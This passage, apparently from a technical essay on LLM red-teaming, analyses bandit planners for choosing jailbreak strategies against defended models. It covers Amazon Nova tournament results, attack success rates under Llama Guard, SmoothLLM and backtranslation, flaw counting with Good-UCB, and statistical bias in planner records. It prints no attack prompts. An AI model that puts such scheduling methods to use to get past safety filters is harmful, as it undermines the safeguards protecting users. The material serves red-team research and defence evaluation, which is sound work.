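| 3 | Code translation: 127 attempts, 63% | The same | 47.5% |
| 4 | Code translation: 73 attempts, 77% | The same | 66% |
| 5 | Altered harmless coding requests: 74 attempts, 12% | Code translation: 45 attempts, 20% | 15.5% |

The strategy the planner used most was the most successful one against only two of the five defenders. Using the most successful strategy throughout would have raised the average success rate from 36.5 to about 46 percent. That figure is somewhat too high, because the strategy that looks best in hindsight has often been lucky. Using a single strategy might also have lowered the diversity score.

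Chance does not easily explain the gap between the two strategies against Defender 1. The most likely cause is that the planner learned from the team's own judges, whose verdicts sometimes differed from the official scoring. The UCB formula also supports this explanation. With the rehearsal setting of $c = 2$, a strategy tried only in its 29 probing attempts would still have had a bonus of about 0.9 at the end of the match. Yet the planner never used two of its seven strategies in the 200 scored conversations. To outscore those two after 140 attempts, the altered coding requests would have needed a success rate of about 50 percent in the planner's record, twice the official figure. Alternatively, the team may have used a smaller $c$ in the tournament.

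For the third tournament, Horal and colleagues added an epsilon-greedy planner that chose among ten types of malicious request, such as ransomware or phishing. They had tried UCB for this too, but with so few attempts per type, it chose almost uniformly. In rehearsal on Llama, epsilon-greedy reached 87.5 percent and round robin 84 percent. Chance could again explain the difference.

RedTWIZ recovered in the final, finishing as the attacking runner-up behind Purdue University's PurCL, according to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025). The final combined another automated tournament with a panel of experts, who also considered how novel the attacks were, so the placing isn't comparable with the earlier ranks. PurCL divided possible attacks into a hierarchy of categories, rather than relying on a bandit to choose from a short list of strategies. It then used Gibbs sampling,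 a statistical method for exploring very large sets of combinations, to find the promising areas.

The 2026 challenge could provide better evidence on repeated patching. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six tournament rounds from March to August and a final in September. Amazon (2026) expects developer teams to retrain their agents or add safeguards as red teams find weaknesses, and every team is to publish a paper. But according to Amazon's *Call for Proposals* (2025), red teams now look for vulnerabilities in applications that coding agents have built, so the results may be less informative about jailbreaks.

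### An old ranking meets new filters

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because the attacks and the underlying model stay the same while the defences change. It tested 30 published attacks on GPT-5.2, first without added defences and then with each of three: Backtranslation, which tries to reconstruct the real intent behind a request; SmoothLLM, which checks whether the model responds consistently to slightly altered copies of a prompt; and Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

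For each of 100 harmful requests, a planner put the attacks in order, and the software tried them until one succeeded or five had failed. The simplest planner used an old ranking, based on success rates for 50 other requests, and never changed it.

Thompson sampling started from the same old rates but gave them little weight. An attack with an old success rate of $p$ began with the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\bigl(5p+1,\;5(1-p)+1\bigr),$$

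so the old record was a weak prior, worth only five attempts. The planner updated the distributions after each request.

Another planner used the language model GPT-4o to rank the attacks for each request, based on the old rates and short descriptions of the attacks and the target. A fourth planner combined this ranking with feedback from earlier requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each planner succeeded on the first try and, after the slash, within five attempts.

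| Added defence | Old ranking | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o's ranking | GPT-4o's ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 / 77 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 39 / 79 | 44 / 79.8 |
| Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 31 / 67 | 39 / 67 |
| SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27 / 54 | 27.6 / 55 |
| Llama Guard | 3 / 19 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 5 / 28 | 14 / 34.6 |

Llama Guard reduced the old ranking's success within five attempts the most, from 77 to 19 percent. The filter lowered success rates in general and also changed the order of the attacks. The attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best.

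Thompson sampling recovered only a small part of this loss. It made about 443 attempts against the filtered model, or 15 per attack on average, so it was still learning for much of the test. Its result is an average over five orderings of the requests, and its success within five attempts varied by 7 points across those orderings. A red team that ran it once could have seen a much smaller gain.

Feedback can also make a planner worse if the old ranking is still good. On Gemma-4-26B without added defences, the old ranking succeeded on the first attempt for 59 percent of requests, compared with 49.8 percent for Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling gave so little weight to the old record that it used attempts to recheck what the ranking already had right.

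GPT-4o's ranking with feedback did best under Llama Guard, even though its feedback had a fairly small effect. The planner gave 30 points to the attack that GPT-4o ranked first, 29 to the second and so on, then added

$$\ln\frac{1+\text{successes}}{1+\text{failures}}.$$

An attack that had failed 20 times without a success lost about three points, the equivalent of three places in the ranking. This penalty raised first-attempt success under Llama Guard from 5 to 14 percent. GPT-4o was also instructed to vary the highest-ranked attacks, which may have helped when the filter blocked one family more than another. The ranking used about 12,000 tokens per request, although the system could reuse about 90 percent of the input from a cache.

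Without added defences, Thompson sampling succeeded within five attempts for 77.6 percent of requests when it started from the old rates and 64 percent when it started without them. The study made this comparison only on undefended models, so it doesn't show whether the misleading old rates still helped once Llama Guard was in place, or whether a red team should have thrown them away.

### No direct test of a mid-run patch

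*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* reset the planners' online learning for each defence, so no planner had to abandon a strategy it had spent hundreds of attempts learning to prefer. The Amazon tournaments also kept each target fixed while the planners learned. Neither the paper nor the tournaments nor any of the fixed-target experiments ran sliding-window or discounted UCB against a language model that changed partway through a run.

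The GPT-5.2 figures allow a rough estimate of what such a test might show. The same attack always came first in the old ranking, so the first-attempt figures are that attack's success rates, 36 percent without added defences and 3 percent with Llama Guard. Suppose a planner has used this attack 300 times when the developer adds Llama Guard, and another attack works 14 percent of the time afterwards. The recovery calculation from the role-play example then gives the number of further attempts before the planner switches.

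| What the planner remembers | Further attempts | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| All results equally | 600 | 66 |
| Results weighted by a discount of 0.989 | 98 | 11 |
| The last 123 attempts | 82 | 9 |
| A weak prior, as in the GPT-5.2 test | 17 | 2 |

The last row describes the situation of the planners in the GPT-5.2 test. They began each condition with little to unlearn, so their results are better evidence about restarting after a known patch than about adapting to an unannounced one.

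Researchers could easily run the missing test by recording the result of every attack on every request, with and without a filter, then replaying those results to each planner and switching to the filtered set partway through. Shukla and colleagues already ran planners on stored verdicts, but for models that stayed the same. A replay would show how fast each planner recovers from the same patch, and a second run without the switch would show how many successes each planner loses by forgetting old results. The test could not cover attacks that adapt to the new filter or patches that depend on the planner's successes, because it uses results recorded in advance.

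### Sliding windows for choosing language models

Sliding-window UCB gave discouraging results in a test on a related problem. In *BALLAD*, Verma, Anand and Ranu (2026) used bandits to choose which of four language models should write the next version of a program for a hard optimisation problem, such as planning delivery routes. The best model can change during a run because each one builds on programs that other models wrote earlier.

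The table gives average scores on three problems, where lower is better, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ballad | 6.134 ± 0.168 |
| UCB | 6.243 ± 0.360 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 6.314 ± 0.094 |
| Random choice | 6.378 ± 0.363 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.517 ± 0.066 |

Sliding-window UCB did worse than ordinary UCB on two of the three problems and slightly better on the third. The experiment gives no sign that forgetting old results helped, but with only three runs and such wide variation, it can't establish which method is better, or even that either beats random choice.

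Verma and colleagues' method, Ballad, did best on average, but probably not because it discards old information. It ranks models mainly by their highest scores, since the goal is to find one excellent program, and it keeps those scores for the whole run. It also gives a model credit when later programs improve on its work, and this credit expires after a set number of rounds. Removing the credit changed the average score only from 6.134 to 6.159.

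The comparison may underestimate how much a sliding window could help on a patched target. In program search, the models' relative strengths tend to shift gradually as the programs improve. A filter that cuts an attack's success rate from 36 to 3 percent makes the old results misleading at once, so a planner has much more to gain by dropping them.

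## Does low regret mean that new jailbreaks keep turning up?

No, a planner can have low regret while nearly every attempt fails, or while it succeeds hundreds of times through the same weakness. A red team that wants new jailbreaks has to reward the planner for finding distinct weaknesses. It also has to keep adding strategies, because the planner can only find weaknesses that its strategies can reach.

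Once patches have cut every strategy's success rate to 2 percent or less, even a planner that chooses at random has low regret. Perfect choices would produce at most 20 successes on average in 1,000 attempts, so the random planner's dynamic regret over those attempts cannot exceed 20.

Until the model is patched, a planner can have no regret while exploiting the same known flaw repeatedly, because every success earns the same reward. The Amazon contest's diversity score was meant to discourage this. A more direct remedy is to reward the planner only when an attempt exposes a flaw not yet on record.

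### When do two successes share a flaw?

Software testers face the same question when they use fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) treats two crashing inputs as the same bug if one minimal fix stops both. The researchers ran 57,142 crashing inputs on 812 versions of a small program called cxxfilt and recorded which version stopped each crash. Nearly all the crashes came from nine bugs. One bug caused 31,103 of them, and another caused two.

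The usual shortcuts did much worse. One popular fuzzer compares which parts of the program each input runs, which made almost every crash look unique. Grouping crashes by the functions running at the time gave 595 groups, about 66 times the number of actual bugs. About 16 percent of those groups mixed different bugs, so a tester who kept one crash from each group could have missed a real bug.

Fixes to language models are rarely minimal. A retrained model may block dozens of unrelated attacks, which the test would count as one flaw. A red team could get closer to a minimal fix by training a classifier on imitations of one successful attack, as Peng and colleagues did, and counting any other success that the classifier blocks as the same flaw. Training a classifier for every success would take a lot of work, so the red team would probably have to sort the successes into rough groups first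 and test a few from each.

The rough grouping can mislead too. Researchers often measure variety by comparing embeddings of the prompts, but in *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that prompts could score as diverse this way even when nearly all of them concerned a few kinds of harm, so they compared harm categories instead. *RedTopic* (2025) counts distinct topics and reports that existing methods with higher success rates tend to cover fewer of them.

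However, several topics can share one flaw. One role-play trick may work for ten kinds of harm, and a single fix could stop all ten. The number of flaws reported therefore depends on how attacks are grouped. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report 47 validated vulnerabilities in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared with 12 for human experts with the same budget. They required their attacks to be diverse because many variants of one jailbreak would have inflated the count.

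### How Good-UCB looks for new flaws

Once a red team can recognise distinct flaws, it needs a planner that looks for them. In *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012) designed one, Good-UCB, for power grid operators. An operator has only minutes to simulate possible equipment failures and must find as many dangerous ones as possible. Several methods can suggest failures to simulate, and finding the same dangerous failure twice is useless.

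Good-UCB estimates each strategy's chance of finding something new on the next attempt. It uses a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a strategy has made $n$ attempts and $f_1$ flaws have appeared exactly once, the estimate is

$$\hat{R}=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This works because each flaw adds almost the same amount, on average, to the estimate as to the true chance of a new find. If each attempt exposes a flaw with probability $p$, the chance that it is still unseen after $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$, so on average it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the chance of a new find. The probability that it has appeared exactly once is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, so it adds $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the average estimate. Over all flaws, the estimate is too high on average, but by no more than $1/n$. The red team doesn't need to know how many flaws exist or how common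 they are.

The planner then adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the strategy with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_i=\hat{R}_i+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n_i}},$$

where $t$ is the number of the current attempt, $n_i$ is the number of earlier attempts with strategy $i$, and $C$ sets how much the planner explores. A flaw counts towards $f_1$ only if it has appeared once across all strategies. If role play exposes a flaw that translation had already found, translation's estimate falls.

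Suppose role play has succeeded in 56 of 80 attempts, 40 times through one flaw, 15 times through another and once through a third. Translation has succeeded in only 3 of 20 attempts, but each success exposed a different flaw. The table compares UCB1 with Good-UCB at $C=0.5$, a value Bubeck and colleagues used in simulations.

| Strategy | Success rate | UCB1 score | Estimated chance of a new flaw | Good-UCB score |
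|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 70% | 1.04 | 1.25% | 0.15 |
| Translation | 15% | 0.83 | 15% | 0.42 |

UCB1 chooses role play and Good-UCB chooses translation. If translation then exposes a fourth flaw, its estimate rises to 4/21, or about 19 percent. If it exposes one of its three known flaws again, the estimate drops to 2/21, or about 10 percent. Good-UCB therefore moves away from a strategy that starts exposing the same flaws again, even if the strategy succeeds every time.

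### What does Good-UCB guarantee?

Bubeck and colleagues compare Good-UCB with an ideal planner that knows each strategy's true chance of finding a new flaw and always uses the strategy with the highest chance. This policy is optimal if no two strategies can find the same flaw, but it can fall short if they overlap. Suppose one strategy always finds flaw A. Two others each find flaw A 40 percent of the time, a flaw that only that strategy can find 40 percent of the time, and nothing otherwise. With two attempts, the ideal planner uses the first strategy and then one of the others, finding 1.4 different flaws on average. Using the other two strategies once each finds 1.44.

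Without overlap, the expected number of flaws that Good-UCB misses in $t$ attempts with $K$ strategies, relative to the ideal planner, is at most

$$17\sqrt{Kt\ln t}+20\sqrt{Kt}+K+K\ln(t/K).$$

For seven strategies and 2,000 attempts, the bound is about 7,960 flaws, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of attempts. The bound falls below the number of attempts at about 40,000 attempts, and even then it is useful only if there are tens of thousands of flaws to find. The theorem also requires a $C$ of about 4.2. In the example, this would make the bonuses 1.1 and 2.3, which would far outweigh the estimates, so the planner would mostly spread its attempts evenly across the strategies.

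Another theorem gives an upper bound on how many attempts Good-UCB needs to bring every strategy's chance of a new find below a chosen level. For seven strategies and a level of 5 percent, the bound is more than two million.

Still, a bad choice does less lasting harm when the goal is to discover flaws than when it is to collect successes. An ordinary bandit planner never recovers a success it loses through a bad choice, but a flaw that Good-UCB misses is left for later attempts to find, unless a patch removes it first. On a fixed target, any reasonable planner eventually finds every flaw its strategies can reach, so its shortfall shrinks to zero.

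Bubeck and colleagues simulated Good-UCB on seven strategies whose initial chances of a new find halved from one strategy to the next, from 51.2 percent down to 0.8 percent. Good-UCB clearly beat rotating through the strategies, even when each strategy had only 128 possible outcomes, but it was well behind the ideal planner. As the number of outcomes grows, their formulas imply that Good-UCB needs at most half as many attempts as rotation to bring every strategy's chance down to 0.8 percent. It also beat rotation in a test with overlapping strategies, where smaller values of $C$ seemed to work better.

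### What does a patch do to the estimate?

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each strategy's chance of exposing each flaw stays fixed, so a patch can make the estimate far too high or far too low.

Suppose the developer fixes all three of translation's flaws, and the fix also blocks everything else that translation could have found. The estimate is still 15 percent. It would normally fall as the same flaws turned up again, but the patch stops them from recurring, so all three stay counted as seen once. Translation has to fail 40 more times before the estimate drops to 5 percent.

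For role play, the estimate may be too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, compare a software bug to a closed door that blocks access to other bugs until a developer fixes it. They use the same formula to help developers decide when to release software, and they treat each estimate as valid only for the version tested. In the example, 55 of the 80 role-play attempts went through two common flaws. Once the developer fixes those, similar attempts may all fail, or many may expose weaknesses that the old flaws had hidden, and the estimate of 1.25 percent does not indicate which will happen.

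After a known patch, a red team should therefore restart the counts for the affected strategies but keep its list of known flaws. If an old flaw can be exploited again, the developer needs to know that a fix has failed, but the flaw isn't a new discovery. A planner with a sliding window needs the same list, because otherwise it would count an old flaw as new once the earlier results had left the window.

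Patching can also help a red team find new flaws, because the attacker can no longer earn easy rewards from old ones. To exploit this, Yun and colleagues trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, periodically retrained the target to refuse the successful attacks, and then reset the attacker to its original state. For comparison, they trained another attacker against a fixed target with the same number of queries.

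Each method's attacks then served as safety training data for a separate copy of the target. The fixed-target method's attacks succeeded 0.07 percent of the time against the copy trained on the patching method's attacks, while the patching method's attacks succeeded 31.28 percent of the time against the other copy. Patching during training had evidently led the attacker to weaknesses that the fixed-target method missed, and it added about 6 percent to the training time. The variety of attacks increased with each round of patching and levelled off after about five rounds.

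### Does an estimate near zero mean that the target is safe?

A low estimate means that the current strategies are unlikely to find anything new. Other strategies may still find plenty.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing by treating program behaviours as species and test inputs as captured animals. One fuzzer ran on an image-processing library for 12 hours and tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash. It had followed 447 paths through the program exactly once each, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. Any undiscovered crash would lie on a new path, so this was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would find one. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

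Red teams could also use the estimate to decide when to stop, but they have far less data. If a strategy has made 100 attempts and no flaw has appeared exactly once, the error bound that Bubeck and colleagues use shows with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a new find is below about 50 percent. If all 100 attempts have failed, ordinary statistics give a much tighter limit of about 3 percent, because a new flaw would have counted as a success.

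Böhme also limits the claim to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files and mutation rules. Even within that range, a search that learns as it goes can suddenly speed up. Ten minutes into the same kind of run, the method predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7 percent of the program's statements five minutes later, but it had covered 83.3 percent.

The judge's mistakes become a bigger problem as new flaws get rarer. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) study this in *NOVA*, using a general model of AI systems that generate and check discoveries. Suppose each red-teaming attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing a new flaw, and the judge mistakes 1 percent of failed attempts for new flaws. In 1,000 attempts, the red team would record about five real flaws and ten false ones. The false ones would probably all look different, so they would raise the Good–Turing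 estimate and draw the planner towards strategies that fool the judge. A person or a stricter judge should therefore check each apparent flaw before the red team records it.

### Adding new strategies

No rule for choosing among strategies can find a weakness that only an attack outside the library would expose. RedTWIZ may have reached this limit in the third Amazon tournament, against the defender that it never broke but the leading team often did.

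*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for new strategies with two AI agents. One reads recent papers on jailbreaking, scores them for novelty and likely effectiveness, and writes code for the most promising attacks. It can also combine ideas from several papers. It tests each new attack on part of HarmBench and revises any that succeeds less than 30 percent of the time. The other agent carries out the red-teaming. A language model picks the attacks for each request, using a record of which attacks and combinations have worked before.

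The system started with four attacks designed by people and added eight of its own. The table compares its success rates on 240 HarmBench requests with those of AutoDAN-Turbo, which also develops its own strategies.

| Target | AutoRedTeamer | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 76% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 2% |

On Llama, the system had a success rate of 75 percent with only the four original attacks and 78 percent with only the added ones. The full library did 7 points better than the original attacks alone, which suggests that the new attacks worked on some requests where the old ones failed, though with 240 requests chance could explain much of the gap. The experiment also counts successful requests, so it doesn't show how many distinct flaws the new attacks exposed.

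The 30 percent threshold is a poor fit for a red team looking for rare flaws. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the entire system succeeded on fewer than 30 percent of requests. An attack that exploits a previously unseen weakness and works 5 percent of the time on a well-defended model may be more valuable than one that works 40 percent of the time on a poorly defended one. A red team could instead keep any new attack that exposes a confirmed new flaw.

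Training a stronger attacker is another way to go beyond a fixed library. *GPT-Red* used self-play, in which the attacker improves against a target that is also learning to resist. Its developers say it has so far had less training on jailbreaks that violate content policies and on attacks spread over several turns. Retraining an attacker on its own successes can also narrow its range. In the model that Avestimehr and colleagues analyse, attacks found early can gain so much weight that the system never reaches others it could originally have found. Pulling the generator back towards its starting distribution prevents this, but can't add attacks that neither distribution contains.

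### Strategies that expire

Bandit theory usually assumes a fixed list of strategies, but some versions let old ones expire and new ones arrive. *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) describes a version designed for online advertisements. An advertisement may disappear after a certain number of showings, much as an attack may stop working after enough successes prompt a patch. It may also disappear at a random time, whether or not anyone uses it, as an attack may when a new model comes out.

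In these problems the average loss per attempt does not shrink to zero, because the planner has to keep looking for replacements. The question is how good a strategy must be to be worth keeping. Suppose that one attempt reveals a new strategy's payoff, and the planner keeps the strategy until it expires if the payoff is at least $\mu$. The long-run average payoff is then

$$\Gamma(\mu)=\frac{E[X]+(1-F(\mu))(L-1)\,E[X\mid X\ge\mu]}{1+(1-F(\mu))(L-1)}.$$

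Here $X$ is the payoff of a random new strategy, $F(\mu)$ is the share of new strategies with payoffs below $\mu$, and $L$ is the average lifetime in attempts. The top line is the expected total payoff from each new strategy, and the bottom line is the expected number of attempts spent on it. The best threshold equals the best achievable average, so a strategy is worth keeping exactly when its payoff is higher than the average the planner could get by continuing to search.

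If new strategies' rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.91 for an average lifetime of 100 attempts and 0.83 for a lifetime of 25. Frequent patches should make a red team less choosy, because it has less time to benefit from a better strategy.

A single attempt doesn't reveal a jailbreak strategy's success rate, so the planner has to try each new one several times. Chakrabarti and colleagues save attempts by stopping a trial once the strategy can no longer reach the required success rate. With ten attempts per trial and a required rate of 35 percent, a strategy needs four successes, so the planner drops it after the seventh failure.

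In simulations with 1,000 options, UCB1 did little better than random choice because it spent nearly all its time exploring. It did far better when it used only a small random subset of the options. The same approach could help a red team with 70 strategies and 400 attempts between patches. If the team picked ten strategies at random for each interval, it could try each one 40 times instead of fewer than six, but it might leave out the best ones.

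Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022), in *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, study an unlimited supply of strategies that get worse with use. This resembles the search for distinct flaws, since a strategy's chance of finding something new falls as it uses up what it can reach. If each use lowers a strategy's payoff by at most $\varrho$, the worst-case regret over $T$ attempts is at least of order

$$\max\{\varrho^{1/3}T,\sqrt{T}\}.$$

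If the list of strategies is limited, the problem does not get much harder when they wear out, because the best available payoff falls for every planner. With an unlimited supply, a fresh strategy with a payoff close to 1 always exists, and the planner has to keep searching for it.

Their planner keeps using a strategy while an optimistic estimate of its payoff is above a threshold, then discards it and draws another. For $\varrho=0.001$ and 2,000 attempts, the threshold is 0.9, and the optimistic bonus is so large that the planner would use a completely useless strategy about 70 times before discarding it. A red team would have to reduce the bonus, as with the other UCB rules. A later paper, *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (2024), also allows for sudden drops in payoff, such as when a strategy has exposed the only common flaw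 it can and little is left to find.

### When is a new strategy worth the attempts?

All these models assume that new strategies are readily available, whereas a red team has to build and test them. The decision therefore depends on how many attempts remain before the next patch. Suppose the best existing strategy has a 1 percent chance of finding a new flaw on each attempt. Developing a new one uses up 100 attempts, and it has a 30 percent chance of working. If it works, 8 percent of its attempts find something new. Ignoring the fact that both rates fall as flaws run out, the new strategy is the better choice with $n$ attempts left if

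$$0.3\times0.08\times(n-100)>0.01n,$$

which means more than about 170 attempts. With 300 left, the new strategy would find 4.8 flaws on average and the old one 3. With 150 left, the new strategy would find only 1.2 and the old one 1.5.

A red team that knows the release date should therefore develop strategies early in each interval. *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* similarly argues that a planner choosing advertisements or news articles shouldn't explore ones that are about to disappear. A strategy that the patch is unlikely to affect can be developed later, since it should still be useful afterwards.

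### When plain success rate is the right goal

A count of distinct flaws gives a weakness that anyone could exploit the same weight as one that almost nobody would find. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten bugs in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Repeated successes matter when a developer wants to know how exposed a model is to attacks already in circulation, because each one represents harm that could happen again.

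*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) has this kind of goal. It measures four things that can't be learned from a count of new flaws: what share of harmful requests an attacker can get through at all, which families of attack work, which kinds of harm are most exposed, and how much effort an attacker needs.

Success rate is also the right measure for checking a fix, when the red team repeats a known attack with variations to see whether any attempt still works. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A planner that rewarded only new flaws would stop this test almost immediately, because even a successful attempt would reveal only a flaw already on record.

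## What can the planner's record say about the patched model?

A planner's record is useful for finding attacks that work, but it is a poor measure of how vulnerable the patched model is. The logged success rate also depends on which strategies the planner chose and how often the judge was wrong, and a patch can change both. To find out whether a patch worked, a red team needs some attempts that the planner does not control.

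### The planner changes the mix of attacks

A bandit planner changes strategies in response to a patch, so two versions of a model face different attacks, as RedTWIZ's opponents did in the second Amazon tournament.

Suppose a red team makes 400 attempts on each of two versions of a model. On the old version, the planner alternates between role play and translation for 200 attempts, then uses role play for 180 of the remaining 200. On the new version, it starts from the old ranking and uses role play for 380 of the 400 attempts.

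| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 140 / 280 (50%) | 171 / 380 (45%) |
| Translation | 24 / 120 (20%) | 3 / 20 (15%) |
| All attempts | 164 / 400 (41%) | 174 / 400 (43.5%) |

The patch made both strategies less successful, but the overall success rate rose because the planner made fewer attempts with the weaker one. To compare the two versions fairly, the red team has to give each strategy the same weight $w_i$ in both and compute the weighted success rate $\sum_i w_i\hat\mu_i$ for each version. With equal weights, the rate falls from 35 to 30 percent.

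The overall rate measures only how often an attacker with this planner and this budget would succeed. The planner has to start in the same state on both versions for their rates to be comparable. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* also measures the attacker's effort by counting the attempts up to the first success, or the full budget of five if none succeeds.

### A strategy that fails early looks too weak

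Computing a success rate for each strategy separately removes the effect of the mix of strategies, but those rates are biased too. Suppose translation works 30 percent of the time, and the planner drops it if the first five attempts all fail but otherwise uses it 100 times in total. In about one run in six, the planner drops it and the recorded success rate stays at zero. In the other runs the rate averages 30.3 percent, only slightly too high, because the 95 later attempts dilute a lucky start. The expected recorded rate over all runs is therefore 25.2 percent, not 30.

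Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this negative bias occurs under two conditions. Improving a strategy's record must never make the planner less likely to choose that strategy, and when the planner doesn't choose a strategy, that strategy's results must not affect which other one the planner chooses. Greedy choice, epsilon-greedy and a version of UCB meet both conditions, and the result extends to Thompson sampling.

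In their smallest example, a greedy planner tries two strategies once each and gives the third attempt to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. The averages are then off by

$$-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac12\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

If both strategies work half the time, both averages are 6.25 percentage points too low. Nie and colleagues also simulated five options over 100 attempts with their UCB rule, and at least three of the five averages were too low in about 74 percent of runs. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) found the same downward bias for every option under UCB and Thompson sampling.

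The bias fades for a strategy that the planner keeps using, so the record is least reliable for strategies it has dropped. After a patch, a developer who sees that translation failed in all five attempts may wrongly conclude that the patch stopped translation attacks.

The strategy that finishes with the highest average probably had some luck, so its average is likely to be too high rather than too low. The theorem assumes that the red team fixed the length of the run in advance. If the team instead stops at the first success, a strategy that works 30 percent of the time will have a recorded success rate of about 52 percent on average.

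### Three ways to correct for the planner's choices

The simplest remedy is to reserve a share of attempts for strategies picked at random, regardless of earlier results, and to estimate each success rate from those attempts alone:

$$\hat\mu_i^{\text{random}}=\frac{\text{successes in reserved attempts with strategy }i}{\text{reserved attempts with strategy }i}.$$

If a red team with seven strategies reserves 10 percent of 2,000 attempts, it gets about 29 results per strategy, as in RedTWIZ's rehearsals. These estimates are imprecise but unbiased. Nie and colleagues tested a version that makes every attempt twice and uses only the second result for measurement.

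The second remedy uses all the results but weights them by how likely the planner was to choose that strategy:

$$\hat\mu_i^{\text{weighted}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t=i\}\,x_t}{e_t(i)}.$$

Here $e_t(i)$ is the probability that the planner would pick strategy $i$ at attempt $t$. With three strategies and epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.3, the planner has a 10 percent chance of picking each of the two lower-rated strategies, so a success with either one counts as ten. It has an 80 percent chance of picking the top-rated strategy, so a success with that one counts as 1.25. On average, these weights exactly correct for the planner picking some strategies more often than others.

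Plain UCB can't supply these probabilities because its choices aren't random. It picks one strategy with probability 1 and the rest with probability 0, and no weight can make up for attempts that had no chance of happening. Epsilon-greedy and EXP3 provide the probabilities directly, and a red team can estimate them for Thompson sampling by repeating the draw many times.

Very small selection probabilities also make the weighted estimate unstable. If Thompson sampling gives a strategy a 0.1 percent chance of being chosen and the attempt succeeds, that one success adds 50 percentage points to the estimate in a run of 2,000 attempts. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) warns that weighting can make inference harder for this reason. In Nie and colleagues' short simulations with epsilon-greedy, weighting removed the bias, but the weighted estimate's mean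 squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain average.

Newer methods are designed to limit this. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) gives later results less weight as the bandit comes to favour certain options more strongly. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) mixes the bandit's choices with random ones, which works for nearly any bandit algorithm. A red team could keep UCB and mix in random choices in the same way.

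The third remedy is a wider confidence interval. An ordinary 95 percent interval assumes that the number of attempts didn't depend on the results. A red team that checks it after every attempt, and stops when the answer looks clear, will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, that all contain the true rate with 95 percent probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula. For results that are either 0 or 1 it becomes

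$$\hat\mu_i\pm0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n_i)+0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of attempts with the strategy and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. The guarantee holds whenever the planner stops using a strategy, so it covers plain UCB. The average is still biased, but the interval is wide enough to allow for that. After 100 attempts it is about 20 points either side, twice the width of an ordinary interval at a success rate of 50 percent. Howard and colleagues also derive tighter versions that need a computer.

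None of these methods can separate two versions of a model after their results have been combined. If a patch arrives halfway through, the weighted estimate is an average over both versions, so the red team should restart each calculation at every patch.

### How many failures show that an attack no longer works?

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 1 percent, a red team needs

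$$0.99^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1,$$

or 299 failures in a row. For seven strategies, that is 2,093 attempts.

A bandit planner won't by itself collect enough evidence to rule out a strategy, because it rarely tries strategies that fail. If the best strategy works 60 percent of the time, UCB1 tries a strategy that never works only about 31 times in 2,000 attempts. Based on those 31 failures, the strategy's success rate could still be as high as 9 percent.

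The red team also has to decide in advance which attempts will count. If it instead searches a log of 2,000 attempts for a long run of failures, it will find 299 in a row about 65 percent of the time, even if the attack's success rate is 1 percent throughout.

Failures from before the patch can't count towards the 299, because the calculation assumes that $p$ is the same in every attempt, and an update can reopen an old weakness. Suppose an attack failed 200 times on the old version and 99 times on the new one. Only the last 99 are evidence about the new version, and they show that the attack's success rate there is below about 3 percent.

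### The judge's mistakes matter more after a patch
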